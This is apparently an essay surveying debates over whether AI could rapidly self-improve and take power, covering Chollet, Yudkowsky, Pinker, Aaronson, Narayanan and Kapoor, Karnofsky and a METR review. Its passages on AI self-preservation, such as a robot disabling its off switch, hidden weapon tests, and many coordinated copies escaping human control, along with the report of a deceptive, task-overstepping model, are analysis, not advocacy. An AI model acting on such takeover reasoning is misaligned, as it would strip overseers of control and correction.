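A hostile AI would still have to find out whether a new weapon worked, although it wouldn't need to cure ageing or get a regulator's approval. In Bostrom's scenario, it would also have to keep the tests secret. Kelly's argument is therefore strong against an AI that takes power within days by inventing new technology, but much weaker against one that relies on hacking, money and persuasion, or that can wait several years.

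### Chollet's essay

In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), Chollet argues that people who expect such an explosion picture intelligence as a "brain in jar" that someone can keep improving without changing anything else. He thinks intelligence also depends on a body, an environment, an upbringing and a culture. He says that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up without human contact never fully acquire language.

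Chollet says that if brains were the limiting factor, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone else found impossible and would take over the world, but they don't. Someone with the same potential 10,000 years ago would have known one language, probably of fewer than 5,000 words, and would never have learned to read. Most of humanity's problem-solving ability is now outside any individual brain, in books, computers and institutions. No person can design a mind greater than their own without these resources, and Chollet expects the same of an AI.

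Cegłowski had made a similar point in his 2016 talk. The castaways in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island* include a brilliant professor, but they can't build a boat. Intel's best chip designers, he said, would need centuries to make a microchip if they were stranded on a desert island.

Finally, Chollet argues that self-improving systems are already common and don't explode. Robots help make better robots, empires use their armies to gain more territory, and investors reinvest their profits. Eventually some other part of the system becomes a bottleneck, or rivals push back. He says science has made roughly linear progress even as society has put far more effort into it.

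### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky went through Chollet's essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (December 2017). His most complete answer is to Chollet's use of the "no free lunch" theorem. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems, and Chollet concludes from this that general intelligence does not exist.

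Yudkowsky's counterexample is a method for predicting coin flips. Suppose a coin lands heads with some unknown frequency θ, and every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely to begin with. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability that the next flip is heads is:

∫θ^(*M*+1)(1−θ)^*N* dθ ÷ ∫θ^*M*(1−θ)^*N* dθ = (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is Laplace's rule of succession. After four heads and no tails, it gives heads a probability of 5/6 and tails 1/6.

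The theorem assumes that every possible sequence of flips is equally likely. If that were true, even a thousand heads in a row would give no information about the next flip, and Laplace's rule would be useless. But if some coins are biased, the rule can learn any bias. It also loses little accuracy by being so general. If 500 of 1,000 flips are heads, the rule assigns the actual sequence about 25 times less probability than someone who always predicts 50–50. If 900 are heads, it assigns more than 10^150 times as much.

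A person is more general still, because a person would notice if a coin alternated between heads and tails. So some methods are more general than others in any world with patterns, including ours. The theorem therefore fails as an objection, but this doesn't show how far a machine could surpass humans.

On IQ, Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same design. Einstein's was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. He argues that the small differences between people are therefore little guide to the effects of a much larger difference, just as humans could reach the Moon even though the smartest chimpanzees never built rockets. This reply undermines Chollet's evidence, but it isn't evidence that a greater intelligence would gain power. When Yudkowsky asks why an AI that thinks a million times faster couldn't "eat the stock market," he is asking Chollet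 to prove a negative.

Yudkowsky's better example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It started with no human games to learn from and, after three days of playing against itself, was better than any human. A single system can therefore surpass knowledge that a civilization took centuries to accumulate, and Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a general AI couldn't overtake human science in the same way. But the rules of Go are completely known, and a computer can play millions of games without doing any physical experiments. Kelly had already given a strong reason why science is different, which is that nobody has a complete set of rules for a cell.

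Yudkowsky also uses chess to question how well human minds combine. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with help from four chess masters. His win shows that a crowd can waste a lot of brainpower, though Kasparov had himself learned from generations of earlier players.

MIRI's earlier reply to Cegłowski makes the more useful point that an AI doesn't have to be a lone genius. A server farm could run many copies, each as clever as Einstein, which share every insight and start with everything humanity has written down. This answers the professor's problem better than it answers the chip designers' problem. Intel's engineers already know how to make chips, but on the island they would lack factories and suppliers, and more engineers wouldn't help much with that. An AI with an internet connection could buy what it needed, but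 it would depend on the human economy until it had built a replacement. Yudkowsky says it could escape this dependence by designing its own biological machinery, but that assumes it has already got past Kelly's laboratory bottleneck.

Chollet claims that no complex real-world system grows exponentially. Yudkowsky offers world GDP as a counterexample, and it refutes the claim as stated. But that growth is far from an explosion. An economy that grows at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, and it keeps growing because many people remove one bottleneck after another. Yudkowsky rightly says that a slow feedback loop doesn't rule out a fast one, and points to the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb. We can't tell from either example whether an AI's feedback loop would be slow or fast.

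He roughly estimates that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but still had to use ordinary computers for their experiments, progress might speed up only 50 times. If they didn't change how they worked, that would mean only about 2% of the original research time was spent waiting for things that hadn't sped up. He also broadly agrees with Chollet that recent science has progressed linearly, but he blames human bureaucracies and expects a single AI to avoid the problem. He offers no evidence for that in the reply.

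### AI research by AI

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides direct evidence about one part of the self-improvement loop: how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. It tested 20 models as researchers on eight AI research problems, such as improving a language model's training data. The same separate AI wrote the code and ran the experiments in every attempt, so the researcher's own coding ability didn't matter. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and could run one experiment at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts, who had the same resources.

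The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing to match what an expert achieved in 40 hours. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' efficiency doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

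In 2017 Kelly could find no evidence that AI performance was doubling at regular intervals. This result is such evidence, at least for one skill. But the models' final scores, regardless of how quickly they reached them, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The models' speed at reaching good results is increasing much faster than their ability to improve on those results.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested a claim close to Kelly's remark that "thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data." They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions of each experiment and the results of earlier ones. They compared these predictions with the simplest guess, that the next score would equal the last. The best models closed about half the gap between that guess's accuracy and the highest accuracy that random noise would allow. Thinking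 can therefore replace some experiments, since a researcher who can predict a result needn't spend hours obtaining it.

The researchers found no genuinely new component in any of the 540 model submissions they classified. They found none in the experts' submissions either, so the 40-hour limit on projects may explain this better than a limit of machines does. A more serious limitation is that the tasks gave fast, clear scores. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison had still had the scores.

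The models also did not have to decide which problems were worth solving. *TASTE*, a benchmark from Anthropic, comes closer to testing that by having models choose between paired proposals for AI safety research. They did worse than human researchers, who, unlike the models, had been able to discuss and revise their judgements.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into a model from *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, to see whether AI research could become self-sustaining. In the model, AI's contribution keeps progress going only if each extra point on an index of general AI ability increases effective research effort by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated 9%, without counting better choices of experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn included better choices, progress in the model sustained itself across most of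 the range of assumptions that Cunningham's team considered plausible.

That result requires AI to direct every experiment and a laboratory to spend nothing on human researchers. If humans still received a third of the research budget, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of the assumptions. If experiments also took more than about 30% of the budget, it wouldn't sustain itself at all. These calculations, which Jaffe and Sherburn call naive extrapolations, show how much the outcome depends on the bottlenecks Chollet described, and that those bottlenecks need not be permanent.

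Chollet has since argued that intelligence itself has a limit. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into knowledge it can apply elsewhere. He compares increasing this efficiency to making a ball rounder, because the gains shrink as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. He counts speed and memory as separate advantages, but they matter in a contest for power. An AI that learned no more from each experiment than a good scientist does could still plan the next one in seconds and share the result with a million copies of itself.

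## Pinker's objections and the later argument about power, 2018–2026

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that an AI would want to compete for power. He made his case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a book about human progress, and expanded it in "Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas", his chapter in the collection *Possible Minds* (2019). He says that takeover stories depend on confusing intelligence with the wish to dominate, treating intelligence as a limitless power to solve any problem, and imagining engineers who would hand over control to a machine without testing it. In a newspaper essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, he likens annihilation by AI to the Y2K bug, the software fault that many people expected to cause chaos on 1 January 2000.

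Häggström (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, and Torres, who studies such risks, accuse Pinker of mishandling his sources. Readers can judge the arguments without settling whether he did.

### Would an AI want power?

Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says that the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that humans combine reasoning with a drive to dominate rivals and collect resources because natural selection is competitive, and that engineers needn't build that drive into a machine.

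Bostrom agrees with nearly all of this. His orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals, and his paperclip machine seeks power only as a means of making paperclips. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives a short version of this reply in *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot that has to fetch the coffee can't do so if people switch it off, so it has a reason to stop them, even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation.

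The strength of that reason depends on how likely people are to switch the robot off. Suppose the robot will succeed with probability *p* if people leave it alone, but they will switch it off first with probability *q*. Its chance of success is *p*(1 − *q*). Disabling the switch raises this to *p*, a gain of *pq*. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, the chance rises from 72% to 90%. If *q* is one in a million, the gain is tiny, and almost any drawback of tampering with the switch outweighs it.

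Russell's argument shows that almost any goal gives an AI some reason to seek power, but not that the reason is always strong. It is weak for a short errand that nobody wants to interrupt, and much stronger for a large, open-ended goal that people might object to, such as making as much money as possible for a company over ten years.

Cegłowski had raised two other doubts about motives in his 2016 talk. He argued that complex minds probably have complex motivations, so a paperclip maximizer might spend its time writing poems about paperclips. He also described a brilliant former roommate who did little except lie around and play *World of Warcraft*. These are fair warnings against assuming that every clever mind is ambitious. But nobody was selecting the roommate for hard work, whereas a company will retrain or replace an AI that doesn't finish its tasks.

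Pinker also discusses an AI that does harm by taking its instructions too literally, such as one that floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam. He thinks this scenario refutes itself because it requires a machine brilliant enough to rewire human brains but too stupid to understand a simple request. He says that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, not extras that engineers might forget to install.

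The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noticed that this argument conflicts with Pinker's first one. In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, he asks why, if intelligence is separate from motivation, a vast intelligence couldn't serve goals that look insane to us. Aaronson is right. Pinker has a good answer to the literal-minded genie, but an AI that understands what people want may not care about it, just as a tax lawyer can understand exactly what a law was meant to achieve and still spend a career getting around it.

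### A much faster Einstein

Pinker's second complaint is that people treat intelligence as a "miraculous elixir". He thinks it is a collection of gadgets, each containing knowledge of how to pursue particular goals in particular domains. He says doomsayers confuse a future AI with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and can therefore calculate the future. He argues, as Kelly had, that a real system can learn about the world only as fast as events happen. Without human cooperation, he writes, it would remain "an impotent brain in a vat".

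In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (June 2022), Aaronson tried to do without a definition of superintelligence by imagining an AI that would say whatever Albert Einstein would say, but think a thousand times faster. Starting with what Einstein knew about physics in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Einstein took about one year and then another ten, and a thousandth of those times is about nine hours and four days.

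Pinker believes that the mind is a kind of computation, so he can hardly deny that a machine could in principle simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson then adds fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself to the thought experiment, along with thousands of copies. He thinks they would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth, whatever people called them.

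Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein." In the early 1950s Einstein said that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombing unless it submitted to a world government. On this argument, thinking faster would have led both men to the same advice sooner.

Pinker also argued that speed helps little in searching for scientific theories, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. For example, if every extra bit of complexity doubles the number of candidates, a search that runs a thousand times faster can cover theories only about ten bits longer, since 2^10 is roughly 1,000. This limit applies to a blind search, but Aaronson pointed out that his AI already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before he sped it up.

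Aaronson has the better argument about whether the idea makes sense, but Pinker's examples are more useful as evidence about power. Einstein transformed physics but had very little success in changing how countries are governed. An AI that could do a thousand years of his thinking might have Bostrom's technology-research superpower and still be a poor strategist. Aaronson accepts that his fast thinkers would have limited ability to manipulate the physical world.

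Pinker and Aaronson continued their debate the next month in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022). Pinker accepts that IQ tests measure something real in people, but he compares IQ to a magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with better engines may also have better sound systems, but nobody could use the rating to design a supercar. He thinks "superintelligence" is like Superman's "superpower", a bundle of abilities that somebody imagined together. Aaronson replied that a 19th-century sceptic could have said the same of a single device for talking to friends, playing music and doing difficult calculations.

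The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has since offered more direct evidence. His *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) cites studies which found that cognitive abilities are positively correlated in rats, primates and birds as well as in people. The same seems to be true of AI models. The ones that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

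That makes the gadget theory look doubtful, and some of Pinker's claims about AI now look wrong. In 2019 he wrote that AI succeeded only at problems that didn't require stepwise or abstract reasoning. In 2022 he doubted that larger models would stop making the silly mistakes that smaller ones made. As Alexander points out, an internal OpenAI model has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow.

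Alexander says his argument requires only that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last, and that this eventually takes them past human intelligence. That is enough to establish superintelligence, but not a takeover. In his review, Aaronson tries to supply the missing step by imagining a mammoth that watches the first humans arrive and reassures itself that it is bigger and stronger. The mammoth was eventually proved wrong, but by Aaronson's own estimate that took between 10,000 and a million years. With even a few decades' warning, people could do a great deal that mammoths couldn't.

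### Would people hand over control?

Pinker's latest long statement on the subject is *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which *Quillette* published on 23 November 2026. It came out of a quarrel with Alexander, who had challenged him to a public debate in September. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined the debate but stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". Four days after the November essay, he appeared in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), an episode of Michael Shermer's podcast.

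Pinker's November essay opens with one ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander helped to write. In that ending, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have aligned it with human wishes. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, then in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have got in its way.

Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. According to Robbins's satirical commentary on the dispute, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points". Pinker made the same complaint in 2018, writing that probabilities for very unlikely events in complex systems mostly reflect how confident somebody feels. He is right, but the same criticism applies to calling something "preposterous".

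Pinker's choice of "AI 2027" is also awkward for him. He argued in 2019 that an AI could not get its processors, power supply and robots unless its victims worked to give it control. In "AI 2027" they do, because the AI seems safe and is making them rich, so the story doesn't depend on anyone being an idiot.

Pinker argues more generally that modern societies don't give untested machines control over everything. He says engineers and governments cut deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents by more than 95% over the last century. His advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer that nobody can switch off is "Don't build one." Aaronson replied that people did build nuclear weapons, for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time, and that a dangerous AI would be harder to contain because anyone can copy code.

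Engineers made cars and factories safer by studying many accidents. That method would not work for an AI takeover that nobody survived, so tests would have to reveal the problem beforehand.

OpenAI provided a real example in September 2026 when it shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

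Pinker can point out that engineers tested the model, disliked what they found and didn't release it, which is how he says technology normally works. His opponents can reply that the unwanted behaviour appeared even though nobody at OpenAI set out to build a deceptive model and there was no history of natural selection to explain it. Deception and overstepping are a long way from wanting to rule the world, but they are the sort of conduct that Bostrom's scenario requires. The tests also caught a model that misbehaved while people were testing it, which the AI in Bostrom's scenario would be careful not to do.

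### Separating intelligence from power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, restated the sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, over decades, with people remaining in control. They argue that debates about superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence. In their view, a capable system has only as much power as people let it acquire. They would therefore put less effort into giving AI the right goals and more into limiting its access, monitoring it and making sure it fails safely.

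This is a better version of the objection than Pinker's because it is compatible with almost any result about what AI models can do. It also explains some human cases well. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, a forum post from 2025, lists people with astonishing abilities to suggest what an AI might be able to do. One of them is Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who remained a major drug trafficker while in prison. Commenters replied that his brother was running the business and that associates brought him suitcases of cash to bribe the staff. Guzmán may well have been clever, but he already had his power when he entered prison.

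Another commenter thought the post understated the danger, since an AI might have all of these abilities at once and run many copies of itself. That is a good reason to expect an AI to be very capable, but Narayanan and Kapoor would still ask who would give it the cash.

They also made a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They reason that much of politics is unpredictable for anyone, so skilled people may already be close to the limit. They made a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, which the persuasion experiments haven't tested.

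Prediction does have limits of this kind. If the error in a forecast doubles every month, an AI with information a thousand times more accurate can predict only about ten months further ahead, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts such limits but questions whether people are near them. It describes a forecasting tournament in which the best amateurs, known as superforecasters, outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away.

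So there was plenty of room to improve on ordinary experts, though there may be much less room to improve on the superforecasters. Ten extra months of foresight could be worth having in a contest for power.

ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison run by the Forecasting Research Institute, measures how close AI has come to matching superforecasters. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101. The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026, with an uncertainty range from December 2025 to January 2028.

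Matching the best humans wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI would not pull clearly ahead. The benchmark is also an imperfect test of their claim, because many of its questions are about subjects like economic statistics rather than politics. But the gap was closing so quickly that there was little sign of a natural barrier just below the level of the best humans. The more interesting evidence will come after AI passes them.

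An excellent forecaster may still be a poor strategist. ForecastBench tests predictions of what will happen, but an AI planning a takeover would need to know how people would respond to things no AI had done before, and it would have few past cases to learn from.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had already made an argument that avoided most of these disputes. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could take over if there were very many of them.

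His calculation relies on the fact that training a large AI model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Whoever trains the first human-level AI will therefore have enough computing power to run a huge number of copies. The number that could run for a year is:

copies = training computation ÷ (computation per copy per second × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky took his estimates from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had used the human brain as a guide to how much computing a human-level AI would need. If training takes roughly 10^30 operations and each copy needs roughly 10^14 operations a second, the computing power used for training could run 10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7), or about 317 million, copies for a year. That agrees with Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million, and it is about one copy for every 25 people alive. The copies could then earn money to pay for more computers.

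The total depends heavily on the inputs. If training needed only a hundredth as much computation, there would be about three million copies. If each copy also needed ten times as much computing power to run, there would be about 300,000, which is the scale of a large organisation rather than a rival civilization.

The argument also assumes that the copies can do nearly everything a skilled person can do through a computer, and that they want to defeat humanity and work together to do it. Karnofsky was asking whether AI could win such a conflict, and left the question of motives for elsewhere. Cooperation is perhaps more plausible among copies of one program than among 317 million people, but the copies would also share blind spots, and a method that exposed one copy might expose them all.

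Karnofsky's scenario doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity or a magic potion, so most of Pinker's objections don't apply to it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection does, because the AI copies would start out on computers that belong to somebody else, doing work that people had given them, and those people could cut them off. The scenario becomes dangerous when so many businesses and governments depend on the copies that switching them off would be ruinous, or when the copies have found computers that nobody else controls.

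### METR's review of present risk

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published the most relevant recent assessment on 20 October 2026. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examines the company's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well.

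Models that can prove famous theorems and break into well-defended test networks still lack some of what they would need to cause a catastrophe. This supports the sceptics' view of current AI, since exceptional ability in several areas has not yet given these models the kind of power Bostrom described.

METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. These findings count against Pinker's confidence in testing, and against any plan that relies on safeguards to keep capable systems from gaining power.

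The review gives those who fear a takeover more reason to worry about the next few years than about the models it covered. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited ability, it will rise as they improve unless safeguards improve too. METR did not show that better models would be able to take over. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that people can keep a machine from gaining power however capable it becomes, but someone would have to build good enough controls.
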